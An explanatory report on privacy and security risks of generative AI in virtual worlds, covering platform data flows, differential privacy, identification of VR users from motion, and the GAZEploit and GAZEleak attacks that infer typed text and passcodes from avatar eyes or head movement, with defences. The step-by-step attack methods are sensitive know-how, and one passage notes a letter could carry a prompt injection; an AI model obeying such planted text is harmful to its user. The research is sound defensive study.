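# Privacy and security risks of generative AI in metaverse environments

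## What does generative AI do in virtual worlds, and what user data does it need?

The metaverse is a loose name for shared, persistent virtual worlds in which people meet through avatars, the digital figures that represent them. Neal Stephenson coined the word in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash* for a three-dimensional world where people escaped a dull physical one. *Generative AI-Driven Metaverse* (Basyoni, Qayyum and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term still has no settled definition. Some authors require full immersion, while others describe a 3D internet that runs on AI and that people reach through extended reality (XR) devices. XR covers virtual reality, which replaces the wearer's view, and augmented and mixed reality, which add digital objects to it. In the broad sense of the metaverse, a headset is optional, and many people visit on a phone or computer.

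Generative models learn patterns from data and produce new text, images, sound, movement, 3D shapes or code. In virtual worlds they build avatars, objects and whole scenes, and power talking characters and assistants that describe what a camera sees. Much of this requires data from users, such as pictures of their faces to make avatars that resemble them, or their words to hold a conversation with a character. That data can leak, a stranger can use it to copy someone's likeness, and an attacker can plant instructions in a model's input.

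### The platforms in late 2026

Roblox, where users play games that other users have made, is the largest example. It had 138 million daily users in November 2026, according to *In the future, everyone's a builder* (Olson, 2026). In July the company began testing Build, a tab in its mobile app that turns a typed request into a basic playable game. By November, Olson reports, more than 500,000 people in a limited number of markets had tried it and published over 70,000 games. Many Roblox users are children. The company opened the Build test to users as young as nine, provided they had passed an age check (Roblox, 2026).

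Build uses several models, some open-source and some Roblox's own. One, Cube, turns a prompt into working game objects, such as drivable vehicles. In November, the company began beta testing a tool that creates a whole location from a description or picture, according to the Russian games site Игромания's *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026).

Established creators use such tools too. *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* (Takahashi, 2026) cites the company's October earnings report, which ranked games by hours played. The count is Roblox's own, and "used AI" could mean anything from one repaired script to an entire game. Roblox also has a connector that lets outside assistants such as Claude operate its editing program, and daily use of it had grown nearly fivefold since the second quarter. When creators use the connector, a company other than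 Roblox may process part of their work.

Meta opened Horizon Worlds in December 2021 as a world for its headsets and spent much of 2026 moving it to phones. *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* (Ryan, 2026) announced that Worlds would become "almost exclusively mobile" and separate from the Quest headset platform. On 17 March Meta told users that headset support would end on 15 June. *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that the company reversed this decision within about a day. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that the reversal was partial, with older worlds kept on headsets and those that run on the newer Horizon Engine dropped. Most of Worlds is now due to migrate to Horizon Create, a mobile app with built-in AI tools for making and playing games. Meta is still working on virtual reality,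 and in September it announced VR glasses that weigh 100 grams (Meta, 2026).

VRChat, a social world popular with headset owners, follows an older pattern in which users meet in rooms that other users built, and many wear avatars they uploaded themselves.

Whether people use a phone or a headset affects how far the research on these risks applies. A headset records head and hand movements many times a second, and some models also track gaze and facial expression. A phone game receives taps, typed text and perhaps voice. Experiments with headsets therefore apply directly to VRChat and the remaining virtual-reality part of Horizon Worlds, but only loosely to a child playing Roblox on a phone. Experiments on generated code or conversation with AI characters carry over to phones more easily.

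### How a generative model learns and produces

A large language model (LLM) learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

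Most image generators, and many generators of 3D shapes and movement, use a method called diffusion. During training a program takes a real example x and mixes in random noise n:

noisy example = a·x + b·n, with a² + b² = 1

The example is nearly clean when b is small and almost entirely noise when b is close to 1. The model estimates the noise in the noisy version, and training reduces the error of that estimate over millions of examples and noise levels. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats this for dozens of steps. A text prompt is an extra input that steers each step.

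An older design, the generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell generated samples from real ones. Ordinary diffusion models and language models have no discriminator, although Basyoni and colleagues describe generative models in general as often having both parts.

Generative models can receive user data through training or in prompts. Training on the data changes a model's weights, and the model may later reproduce parts of the data, which is called memorisation. Data used only in a prompt does not change the weights, and its exposure depends on who processes the prompt and how long they keep it. Roblox says its AI models can make working objects because they were trained on a very large set of 3D models and game data, but it does not name the people who made those 3D models.

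Inside a model, inputs become latent representations, which are lists of numbers that summarise them. In a simple example, the autoencoder, an encoder E turns an image x into a shorter list z = E(x), and a decoder D turns z back into an image. Training adjusts both to bring D(z) closer to x. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and a widely used type of image model compresses it to 16,384, so the encoder has to keep what matters for redrawing the picture and discard the rest. Similar images tend to get similar latents, so a small change in the numbers may turn a neutral mouth into a smile.

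An avatar system can save bandwidth by sending latents, which are lists of numbers that encode a user's expression, instead of video. Although nobody can read a face in these numbers, they are not anonymised data, because anyone with the matching decoder can redraw the face. Even without the decoder, an observer may be able to tell that two latents are close together and probably come from the same person.

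### One user's data, from headset to shared world

Suppose a woman named Nadia puts on a new headset and joins a shared virtual world. A single product may not do everything described below.

Nadia first needs an avatar. Cameras photograph her face from several angles, and a model fits a 3D figure to the pictures. If the headset does the computing, the photographs can stay on it. If the device maker's servers do it, the maker receives the photographs, and a break-in there would expose her face, which she cannot change like a password. The app developer needs only the finished avatar. Other users' devices must receive enough data to draw the avatar, which may be enough to copy it. A platform can also collect a face image without a headset. Roblox, for example, requires a facial age check before a user may chat. In a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox said it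 also looks for patterns of play that suggest a user's recorded age is wrong and may then ask for another check.

Once Nadia starts to move, the headset tracks her head and hands, and possibly her eyes and face, and a model can fill in the parts of her body that no sensor covers. The device maker's software handles the raw sensor readings, the developer's app receives positions and angles, and everyone in the room receives the resulting animation. Encryption protects this stream from an eavesdropper on the network, but not from the other people in the room, who need to see Nadia move to interact with her. Her movements may be distinctive enough for someone who never learned her name to recognise her when she uses a new one.

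Next she asks aloud for a red sports car. Roblox's *RDC 2025* (2025) describes two services that a developer could combine to handle this request, one that turns speech into text and another that turns a text prompt into a car that drives. The request passes through the developer's app to whoever runs the models, either the platform or an outside provider. A voice recording can also capture a second person in Nadia's living room, and someone could use it to imitate Nadia's voice. The car is another risk because it comes with program code that might do something Nadia did not ask for. Records of such requests can also remain after a session ends. Roblox's *Creator Roadmap 2026* (2026) lists chat history that persists across sessions as a feature of the assistant in its editing program.

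Nadia holds up a letter and asks her headset's assistant what it means. The headset passes a camera image to an image-and-text model. Unless that model runs on the headset, its provider receives the letter and anything else in view, such as a laptop screen or a child on the sofa who was not asked for consent. The device maker may also receive the image, and so may the app's developer if Nadia has given the app access to the camera. The letter could also contain a prompt injection attack, which is text that the model may treat as instructions and act on.

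Last, Nadia talks to a shopkeeper whose replies come from a language model. Roblox offers developers text generation and synthetic speech for such characters. Her words go to the developer and the model provider, and other users may overhear them. She might tell a friendly shopkeeper things she would never type into a form, and the developer decides what the shopkeeper asks.

Any recipient can learn something Nadia never disclosed from only part of the record. *Security and Privacy in the Musical Metaverse* (Turchet and Kłosiński, 2026), a threat analysis of virtual concerts and rehearsals, argues that privacy risks often come from combining data and drawing inferences, without any break-in. Any description of a defence therefore has to specify which recipient it protects against. For instance, running a model on the headset keeps data from the model provider, but other users still see the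 avatar.

### Recognising a person: identification and verification

Research on avatars and movement reports two kinds of recognition, and their numbers are not interchangeable.

Identification means finding which person in a group a sample came from. An attacker might have recordings of 100 named people, receive an unlabelled recording, and pick the closest match. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time with 100 people and 50% of the time with two, so identification accuracy means little without the group size.

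Verification checks whether a sample belongs to the person the user claims to be. The system compares the new sample with a stored one, computes a similarity score, and accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold. The false-accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. A stricter threshold lowers the false-accept rate but raises the false-reject rate. A study should report both, because a system could achieve a false-accept rate of zero by refusing everyone.

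A check that works well for verifying a person's identity can be a poor way to find that person in a large group. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 impostor attempts succeed, which might be tolerable for entering a game. But if the same comparison and threshold are used to search for Nadia among 1,000 strangers, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one stranger matches is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

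False-accept rates also depend on who the impostors were. Many experiments compare each participant with the others, who weren't trying to imitate anyone. The resulting rate is weak evidence of how often a system would accept an attacker who has recorded the victim and uses a generative model to imitate her.

### Differential privacy

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, and the usual one is differential privacy. It limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Let M be a computation that includes some randomness, such as the training of a model or the publication of a statistic. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

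P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every S. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance of appearing without Nadia's data, her data can raise that chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%. The same bound applies to membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given item was in a model's training data. Let S contain the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "Nadia was in it". An attacker who gives that answer 1% of the time when she was absent can give it at most 2.7% of the time when she was present. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 73% confidence that she was present.

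The δ term allows for rare failures of the privacy guarantee. Designers choose a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because a program that published the full record of one randomly chosen person would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n despite exposing that person.

For example, a developer could apply this guarantee when publishing how many visitors looked at a virtual billboard. One visitor changes the count by at most 1. The developer adds Laplace noise, which is random noise with a probability density proportional to e^(−|noise|). Changing the true count by 1 then changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e, so ε = 1. The noise exceeds 3 in either direction about 5% of the time, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 but enough to make a count of four useless.

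The protection that a stated ε guarantees depends on the number of releases and the unit of protection. Guarantees weaken as releases accumulate. Under the simplest accounting, ten releases at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10, and the factor e^ε grows from 2.72 to about 22,000. The definition above protects everything that one person contributed, but a designer can apply the same formula to a single frame of movement. An hour of tracking at 90 frames a second contains 324,000 frames, so ε = 1 for each frame guarantees very little protection for the hour as a whole. A differentially private statistic also does not hide the live avatar unless the headset adds noise to the movements before sending them.

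### How the surveys sort the threats

Surveys list largely the same threats, which Turchet and Kłosiński summarise as user profiling through sensors, identity theft and avatar impersonation, unauthorised access and leaks, attacks on the network, and newer AI-driven threats such as deepfakes. In their own analysis, they sort threats by the part of the system where they arise: network, application, data and AI, device, intellectual property, and social life. They also use two standard checklists, STRIDE for security (with headings such as spoofing and tampering) and LINDDUN for privacy (with headings such as linkability and identifiability).

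Checklists help designers avoid overlooking risks, but they do not show that an attack works or how often it happens. Turchet and Kłosiński presented theirs to 14 experts from 13 organisations, who ranked leaks of brain and body signals and the disruption of live streams highest, ahead of avatar impersonation. They had asked the experts to anticipate problems, and they state that the answers record perceived future risk, not past incidents. All 14 experts belonged to one research consortium whose projects include brain-computer interfaces, so their concern about brain and body signals may reflect the consortium's work more than the data an ordinary headset collects.

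The surveys of generative AI have a different gap. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence meets Extended Reality* (Ning, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 papers, selected from 673 candidates, that used a generative model with an XR device and went beyond theory. Of these, 43% were about design and 17% about education and training. The review lists security, privacy and child protection among the areas needing more research. Its search ended in April 2025, before Roblox released Build. Basyoni and colleagues found that earlier surveys mostly treated generated content and the metaverse separately. Their own survey concentrates on methods for detecting generated content and ways to fool the detectors. Most experiments that measure specific threats come from neighbouring fields, such as biometrics, machine-learning privacy and computer graphics, and few took place inside a large public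 virtual world.

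## What do an avatar's movements and gaze reveal about its user?

Suppose Nadia returns to a virtual world under a new username, with a robot avatar instead of a woman. Her head and hands still control the avatar. Her height affects how high her headset sits, her arms limit how far the robot can reach, and her habits affect how fast she turns and how she gestures. The new avatar may stop people recognising her old avatar or her face, but everyone in the room still receives her movements.

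Experiments have shown that people can recognise each other from movement alone. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 study by Cutting and Kozlowski in which viewers saw only eight moving points attached to each of six people. Viewers who knew the six identified the right friend 38% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. Strangers judged gender correctly 63% of the time.

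A basic headset tracks only the head and the two hands. It records three numbers for the position of each and three for its rotation, or 18 numbers per reading, and takes 60 to 144 readings a second. At 90 readings a second, one minute of play produces 97,200 numbers.

### Finding one player among 55,541

Before 2023, the largest study of identification in virtual reality had 511 participants, all in a laboratory. Nair, Guo and colleagues found a much larger group in Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music with a virtual sword in each hand. Some players install an add-on called BeatLeader to compete on a public leaderboard. With each score, the add-on uploads a recording of the player's head and hand movements so others can check that the score is genuine. BeatLeader's administrators gave the researchers almost 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 players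 in more than 40 countries.

An earlier method summarised each of the 18 streams of numbers by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, giving 90 numbers for each stretch of movement. Nair and colleagues added information about the blocks the player was facing, so that a model could compare how different people hit the same pattern. They trained models made of many small decision trees on five minutes of movement per person. They tested these models on separate play sessions, so a model could not succeed just by learning where in the room someone stood that day.

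The system identified the right player out of all 55,541 in 94.33% of cases with 100 seconds of movement, and in 73.20% with 10 seconds. Random guessing would be right about 0.0018% of the time. Fixed traits such as height could be enough to tell people apart in a group of 511 or fewer, but among 50,000 many players share the same build, so the models had to use differences in how they moved.

To repeat this, an attacker would first need some labelled recordings. The system matches a new recording to a known account, which someone must still connect to a name. It also always picks one of the players it was trained on, so it would misidentify a newcomer unless the attacker added a test for poor matches. All the recordings came from one game, in which everyone performs the same few strokes in response to the same kinds of block. Friends chatting in VRChat have no such common task for an attacker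 to compare.

### Guessing age, health and background

Movement can also reveal things about a person the attacker has never seen before. For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), Nair, Rack and colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players in spring 2023. They asked about 50 questions on subjects such as demographics, health, body measurements, musical and athletic background, clothing and the room where each person played. With the players' consent, they downloaded up to 100 recordings of each player and trained a model to predict the survey answers from head and hand movements. The model reliably predicted more than 40 of 50 chosen attributes.

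Researchers can train a model to infer a player's gender or age group in almost the same way as they train one to identify the player, by changing the labels in the training data. This makes it hard to promise users that a developer who collects movement data for one purpose could not use it for another.

The researchers picked 50 attributes that they thought movement might reveal, so "more than 40 of 50" is not a success rate for private facts in general. They also reduced every attribute to a choice between two groups, such as people who had never married and everyone else. For measurements such as height, they usually left out a wide band of people in the middle, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than two random users. They aimed to show that movements contain this information, and said that a real system might need a different kind of model.

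A reliable difference between groups can still produce poor guesses about individuals, especially for rare traits. If 5% of users had a certain health condition, and a model were right 80% of the time both for people with it and for people without it, then among 1,000 users the model would flag 40 of the 50 who have the condition and 190 of the 950 who don't. Only 17% of the flagged users would have it. An advertiser might still find the model useful, but an insurer who relied on it would treat many healthy people as ill.

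### Who could do this, and what researchers have tested

Work on the subject has grown quickly since then. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of structured review), Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers, of which 34 were available before August 2022 and 100 appeared later. They searched the main computing databases in May 2026 and manually checked every paper that a leading privacy conference had published since 2000. They selected 89 papers after screening 10,827 records by title, abstract and full text, and found the other 45 by following citations. The review classes 62 of the papers as attacks and 50 as defences.

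Ibragimov and colleagues sort possible attackers by how they get the motion data. None of them has to break into anything.

*Device adversaries* control the headset or its operating system. They receive the most precise data, before any privacy software can alter it, and may decide whether such software runs. They are also easy to identify and sue.

*Real-time adversaries* receive a user's movement data during a live session. A developer can read this data through the headset's programming interface. Another user can record the avatar on screen and estimate its joint positions from the video. Victims may never find out who made the recording, but it is likely to be short or taken from a bad angle.

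*Post-hoc adversaries* work from stored data such as research datasets, application logs and leaderboards. Anyone who downloaded recordings from BeatLeader would be in this group. They can take their time and leave little trace, but they have only the data that someone else chose to record.

Software that disguises movement data before it leaves the headset, such as the system in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023), can therefore help protect a user from other users but not from the headset's maker.

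The review also groups the attacks by what the attacker learns.

| Risk | Example | Attack papers, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Two accounts belong to one person | 49 |
| Demographics | Age, gender, income | 8 |
| Health and physiology | An impairment, heart rate | 8 |
| Cognitive and affective states | Stress, attention | 7 |
| Behaviour, intent and preference | Interest in a product | 3 |

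The counts add up to more than 62 because seven papers study at least two risks. Recognition here covers identification, verification and linking accounts. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that it is the most studied risk because criminals can use it directly. If a password leaks from one account, an attacker could use movements to find the same person's other accounts and try the password there. Recognition is also easier to study, because every recording in a dataset already has a participant number, whereas researchers studying stress or illness have to measure it. The table is therefore a poor guide to which harm is most likely. Only three papers study intentions and preferences, so researchers know little about how much an advertiser could learn from the way someone moves around a virtual shop.

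Research on attacks is also uneven across kinds of movement. Forty attack papers use head movements, 28 use hands and 28 use eyes, but only three use the whole body and one uses the face. Expressive avatars send more facial and whole-body data, the kinds researchers have studied least.

Ibragimov and colleagues also warn about comparing accuracies from groups of different sizes. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two candidates, but with 55,000 it is 27,500 times the chance rate of about 0.0018%. Similarly, 95% accuracy among 30 volunteers is very weak evidence of how a system would perform among millions of users. They recommend that researchers report results at several group sizes from the same data.

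### Different activities and later weeks

The evidence that an attacker could follow Nadia from one app to another is much weaker than the Beat Saber result suggests. The Beat Saber study did not test whether a model trained on one app could identify users in another. In a 2019 laboratory study by Pfeuffer and colleagues, described by Nair, Guo and colleagues, 22 people pointed, grabbed, walked and typed in virtual reality in two sessions. The best model identified them with 40% accuracy, well above the 4.5% expected by chance but low for such a small group. The study had far less data than BeatLeader and used an older kind of model, so its results can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the variety of tasks.

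*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on how time affects identifiability. It used recordings from a university course that met in virtual reality for about 30 minutes a week over eight weeks. The students talked in groups and built things together, which is closer to ordinary social use than a rhythm game. The analysis covered 183 students with at least five sessions and two hours of data each. The researchers rotated every recording so that the student always faced the same way, and gave the model only speeds and accelerations, which removes direct clues such as head height.

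The model could identify a student from about five minutes of movement with 71.70% accuracy when it was trained on other parts of the same sessions. Accuracy fell to 49.18% when it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, so some of what makes a person recognisable changes over time. The lower figure is still far above chance, which is 0.55% among 183 people. Miller and colleagues estimate that 49.18% in a group of that size corresponds to 68.19% in a group of 30.

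They then trained the model on one week's data at a time and tested it on each of the other weeks. They measured how often the model ranked the right person above one randomly chosen other person, a score that does not depend on group size. Guessing would score 50%. The fitted score fell from 86.30% with a gap of one week to 74.44% with a gap of seven. Earlier results are consistent with this decline, though they come from different activities. A study with no delay between training and testing reached 95% among 511 people, while a study of people using a surgery simulator reached 42% after a week. An experiment with irregular gaps found no decline over a few days but a clear one after 7 to 18 months.

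These results also show a weakness in the 94.33% figure from Beat Saber. That study treated recordings as separate sessions if more than ten minutes had passed between them, so a player's training and test sessions could come from the same afternoon. It did not measure how accuracy changed with the time between sessions.

Still, a patient attacker can make up for much of the decline. When Miller and colleagues gave the model two whole later sessions of about 25 minutes each, accuracy rose from 49.18% to 77.60%. They also found that short samples from many sessions identify people better than long samples from a few. A platform that someone uses every week gets such samples through normal use and can keep its profile of that person up to date. A stranger who recorded Nadia once at a virtual concert would find it much harder to identify her a year later.

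### How GAZEploit read typing from an avatar's eyes

Eye movements can also expose what a user types. Apple's Vision Pro headset lets its wearer type on a floating keyboard by looking at a key and pinching finger and thumb. Because Apple treats gaze as sensitive, the operating system runs the keyboard itself, and apps do not receive the continuous stream of gaze directions. But in video calls, the headset can replace the camera picture with a Persona, a realistic avatar generated from a scan of the wearer's face. The Persona's eyes copy the wearer's, so anyone on the call could watch where she looked while she typed.

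Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *GAZEPLOIT*, turned this into an attack that needs only a video of the Persona. Of the 30 participants, 23 joined a Zoom call from the headset and typed messages, passwords, addresses and passcodes between other activities, such as watching a film and playing a game. Fifteen people, including the other seven, later typed sentences for a second dataset.

The attack first extracts two signals from each video frame. One is the ratio between the width and height of the eye opening, which shows blinks. The other is gaze direction, which Wang and colleagues estimated with an existing neural network trained on photographs of real faces. The Persona is realistic enough for that network to work on it.

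People blink less when they concentrate, and during typing their gaze stays in a small area and moves in a regular rhythm. In a demonstration, the user blinked once in 40 seconds of typing, compared with about once every seven seconds during other activities. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, a model suited to sequences, to recognise typing from these blink and gaze patterns. With training data from at least 18 people, it distinguished typing from other activity in the remaining people's recordings with 98.1% accuracy. It found 97.2% of the real typing (its recall), and 90.5% of what it labelled as typing was correct (its precision).

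**Finding each keystroke.** Eyes move in quick jumps, called saccades, and rest between them in fixations. Someone who types by gaze jumps to a key, rests on it and pinches. To separate the two, the attack computes how steady the gaze is in a short window of frames:

S = the average of cos(α) over all pairs of frames in the window

where α is the angle between the gaze directions in the two frames. If the eyes don't move, every angle is zero and S = 1. A jump makes S dip. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9996, which corresponds to an angle of about 1.6 degrees, and counted deeper dips as jumps. They ignored a dip that came within half a second of a deeper one, since people often make a small correction after landing on a key. Each rest between the remaining jumps counts as one keystroke.

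The attack detected 12,428 of the 12,839 keystrokes that participants made in the typing sessions it had found, a recall of 96.8%. It also reported 2,039 keystrokes that never happened, which gives a precision of 85.9%. It tends to miss double letters, because the eyes don't need to move between the two t's of "better".

**Guessing the key.** The attacker doesn't know where the keyboard floats or how large it is. But the keyboard faces the user, so the average gaze direction points roughly at its centre. Let x be the distance along that average direction and u = (u_x, u_y, u_z) the direction of a single glance. On a keyboard at distance d, the glance lands at

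(y, z) = (u_y, u_z) · d / u_x

The landing points spread out more from side to side than up and down because a keyboard is wide, so the spread shows the keyboard's orientation. Keys near the edge, such as A, P, space and return, are used often enough in normal text to mark its borders. The attack then places a bell-shaped probability distribution around each landing point to allow for error, adds up the probability that falls on each key, and ranks the keys by that total.

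The table shows how often the right key was among the top guesses for characters typed by the 23 people in the main dataset.

| Text | One guess | Three guesses | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 61.8% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 69.6% | 73.0% |

For passcodes, the single-guess accuracy of 59.1%, against 10% by chance, is much stronger evidence than the five-guess figures that news reports mostly repeated. The five-guess figure is the least impressive because a keypad has ten digits, so five random guesses would include the right one half the time.

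These rates are also for single characters, whereas an attacker wants the whole text. Messages are the easiest to recover because a dictionary can rule out most combinations of letters. The attack recovered 858 of the 1,575 words in the sentence dataset, with an average of 4.3 attempts for each. A dictionary doesn't help in the same way with passwords, but Wang and colleagues calculate that five candidates per character shrink the search for an 8- to 12-character password to between 390,000 and 240 million combinations, few enough for an old computer to try. The search succeeds only if the right character is always among the five. If errors are independent, this happens for about 12% of 8-character passwords (0.77⁸) and 4% of 12-character ones. The attacker would also need a way to test millions of guesses, such as a stolen password file, because a login page would normally block them after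 far fewer.

The researchers directly measured how often the attack recovered whole six-digit passcodes. It found 8.3% of them on the first attempt, 16.6% within four and 25.0% within 32. They write that this success rate would let an attacker unlock the device within hours, but the Vision Pro allows only ten failed attempts, so someone who has also stolen the headset has a realistic chance of between 16.6% and 25%. That is still alarming, because ten random guesses at a six-digit code should succeed only 0.001% of the time.

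Real attackers would face less controlled conditions than a planned Zoom session, but they would also have some advantages. Wang and colleagues needed no training data from the victim. Their accuracy on typed sentences rose by around 10% over the first few as volunteers got used to typing with their eyes, so what the headset's regular users type would presumably be easier to infer than what most of the volunteers typed.

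### Apple's fix and what it leaves open

The researchers told Apple about the attack in April 2024, according to MacRumors (2024). Apple fixed it at the end of July in version 1.3 of visionOS, the headset's operating system, and disclosed the problem in its security notes on 5 September. The fix suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. INCIBE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), rates the problem's severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. heise online's *Vision Pro* called the solution rather brutal, because the avatar vanishes from the call while its owner types. It also reported that the attack had been carried out only in the laboratory and that nobody had been hacked.

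Hiding the Persona while the user types is a blunt defence against GAZEploit, but it leaves the attack no video to analyse. Blurring the avatar's eyes or delaying their movements might still leak some information. Other people on the call can still see when the avatar disappears and for how long, so they can infer that the user is probably typing, but not what.

However, the fix only works with the system keyboard, and the wearer's eyes remain visible at all other times. For example, Apple's description of the fix gives no reason to think that the Persona would disappear if a web page drew its own number pad. It is an open question whether an attacker could work out what someone entered on such a pad, or which of two products a shopper was looking at. *Apple Vision Pro* (2026), a review of 104 papers about the headset, points out that Apple still withholds continuous gaze data from developers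 while showing the wearer's eye movements to everyone on a call. The review counts only two papers that focus mainly on misuse, risk or exclusion, so the lack of further published attacks on the Persona is weak evidence that none would work.

Apps can also learn something about a user's gaze without analyzing her avatar. *Apple Vision Pro* describes a research tool called iTrace that records where the user is looking each time she pinches or presses a button. Those occasional samples were enough to draw heatmaps of her attention.

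On headsets where people type with their hands, the avatar's hand movements can reveal what they type in a similar way. *Non-intrusive and Unconstrained Keystroke Inference in VR Platforms via Infrared Side Channel* (2024) cites work by Su and colleagues on Rec Room, a social app that sent users' hand movements over the network without encryption, so an eavesdropper could infer keystrokes from them. Encryption would prevent an eavesdropper from doing this, but not other users in the room.

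*VRSafe* (2026) presents a virtual keyboard designed to protect passwords against this kind of inference. It mixes "ghost characters" into the typing and can detect a login attempt that uses a password inferred from someone's keystrokes. Some participants in the user study mistook the ghost characters for a bug and gave up on the task. The design addresses attackers who watch the user's physical movements, and the paper leaves text typed by avatars for future work.

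Apple's fix also has no effect on an attacker in the same room. When people look at something, they tend to turn their heads slightly towards it, and a headset makes the turn easier to see. In *GAZEleak*, Heo, Lee and Kim (2026) filmed Vision Pro wearers from the front as they entered six-digit passcodes. Their software finds the six pinches in the video and measures how the head moves between them. It uses each of the five movements to estimate how many columns and rows the gaze travelled on the keypad, then scores all one million possible codes by how well they fit these estimates.

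The attack placed the right code among its top ten guesses for 10 of 18 test codes, and the headset allows ten attempts. The software was trained on labelled examples from the other two participants, with none from the person under attack. But all three participants had co-written the paper and knew what the experiment was for. The attack found all six of one participant's codes, four of another's and none of the third's. It also combined five recordings of each code. When the software was trained on examples from the same wearer, a single recording was typically enough for the most exposed participant. For the least exposed, the right code was typically about a quarter of the way down the list of a million, where random guessing would put it halfway.

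Heo and colleagues filmed in 4K, but their attack still worked when they reduced the video to 540 lines or to six frames a second, which an ordinary security camera can record. They tested only frontal views of seated people, so a ceiling camera may do worse.

Both GAZEploit and GAZEleak rely on knowing where each key is. Wang and colleagues suggest a keyboard that shuffles its keys, so that an observer could see the pattern of movements but couldn't turn it into digits. Users would have to search for every key, so they would type more slowly and make more mistakes. That may be acceptable for entering a six-digit passcode, but hardly for writing a message.

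## Can users disguise how they move and still prove who they are?

Nadia's robot avatar hides her face but copies her movements, which may identify her. To stay anonymous, she would have to change her movements too. How well that works depends on where the change happens and what the attacker knows about it.

### Where a defence can act

Ibragimov and colleagues sorted the 50 defence papers in their review by the point at which each defence acts.

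| Where the defence acts | Papers, of 50 | Who still receives the original movements |
|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | 3 | No one who relies on the headset's data |
| In the live stream | 27 | The device maker |
| In stored recordings | 20 | The device maker and anyone who received the live session |

A user can physically change what the sensors pick up, for example by wearing shoes that alter her walk, covering the eye-tracking sensors or deliberately moving differently. The other defences use software to alter the sensor readings, either before apps and other users receive them or before someone publishes a recording.

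Only a physical defence works against the device maker, which receives the sensor readings before any software can alter them. An awkward shoe, for example, changes how the user moves, so the maker never receives data on the user's normal movement. But physical defences can be tiring or uncomfortable and may make tracking less precise, which could explain why so few researchers have studied them.

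The evidence for these defences is uneven. The studies included between 4 and 56,082 people, with a median of 61. Of the 50 papers, 42 cover defences against recognition, while only one covers hiding mental states such as stress. Defences in 28 papers protect eye movements and those in 27 protect head movements, but an attacker can use head movements if only eye movements are disguised. Only 10 of the 30 papers on physical and live defences had people try or judge the result.

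The papers also differ in the attackers they assume. An *oblivious* attacker doesn't know that people are disguising their movements, and tries to recognise them after training only on their ordinary movements. An *adaptive* attacker knows about the disguise and can train on disguised movements. Ibragimov and colleagues found 26 papers that tested only oblivious attackers, 11 that tested only adaptive ones and five that reported both. A defence that defeats only oblivious attackers may stop working once its code becomes public.

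### Why noise is a weak disguise

The simplest disguise adds a random error to each position. The movement looks jittery, but an attacker can remove much of the error by averaging. Suppose software adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 cm to the height of Nadia's headset, 90 times a second. If she stands still for ten seconds, the average of 900 readings has a standard error of 5/√900 cm, or less than 2 mm. The attacker can therefore estimate her height closely, even though the noise hides where her head was in any one frame. Smoothing removes sudden movements but leaves height and reach almost unchanged. A third method, temporal downsampling, keeps fewer readings per second, which makes movement look jerky.

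MetaGuard, an earlier system, adds noise to body measurements such as height and arm span. It guarantees differential privacy only for those measurements and leaves the rotations of the head and hands unchanged. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* showed that these rotations can identify people. The researchers trained a neural network on more than three hours of Beat Saber play from each of 500 people. Given only one number per frame, how far the left hand had turned, the network identified the right player in 84% of 30-second samples. In a separate test with 1,000 players, an adaptive attacker identified 96.3% of MetaGuard users, compared with 96.5% without protection.

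Noise also degrades the movements that other people see. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) asked 286 people to rate altered Beat Saber recordings. Each person saw one method (random noise, smoothing or downsampling) at five strengths, which moved the recorded positions by 1 to 11 cm. They rated how inaccurate and delayed the movements looked, how much privacy risk remained, whether they trusted the method and whether they would share the recording. The other ratings explained willingness to share much better than the distance in centimetres did, although distance still mattered. Most earlier papers that measured usefulness used only such distances. The study did not show that the recordings people liked were safe, because a viewer's impression of privacy risk is different from an attacker's success rate.

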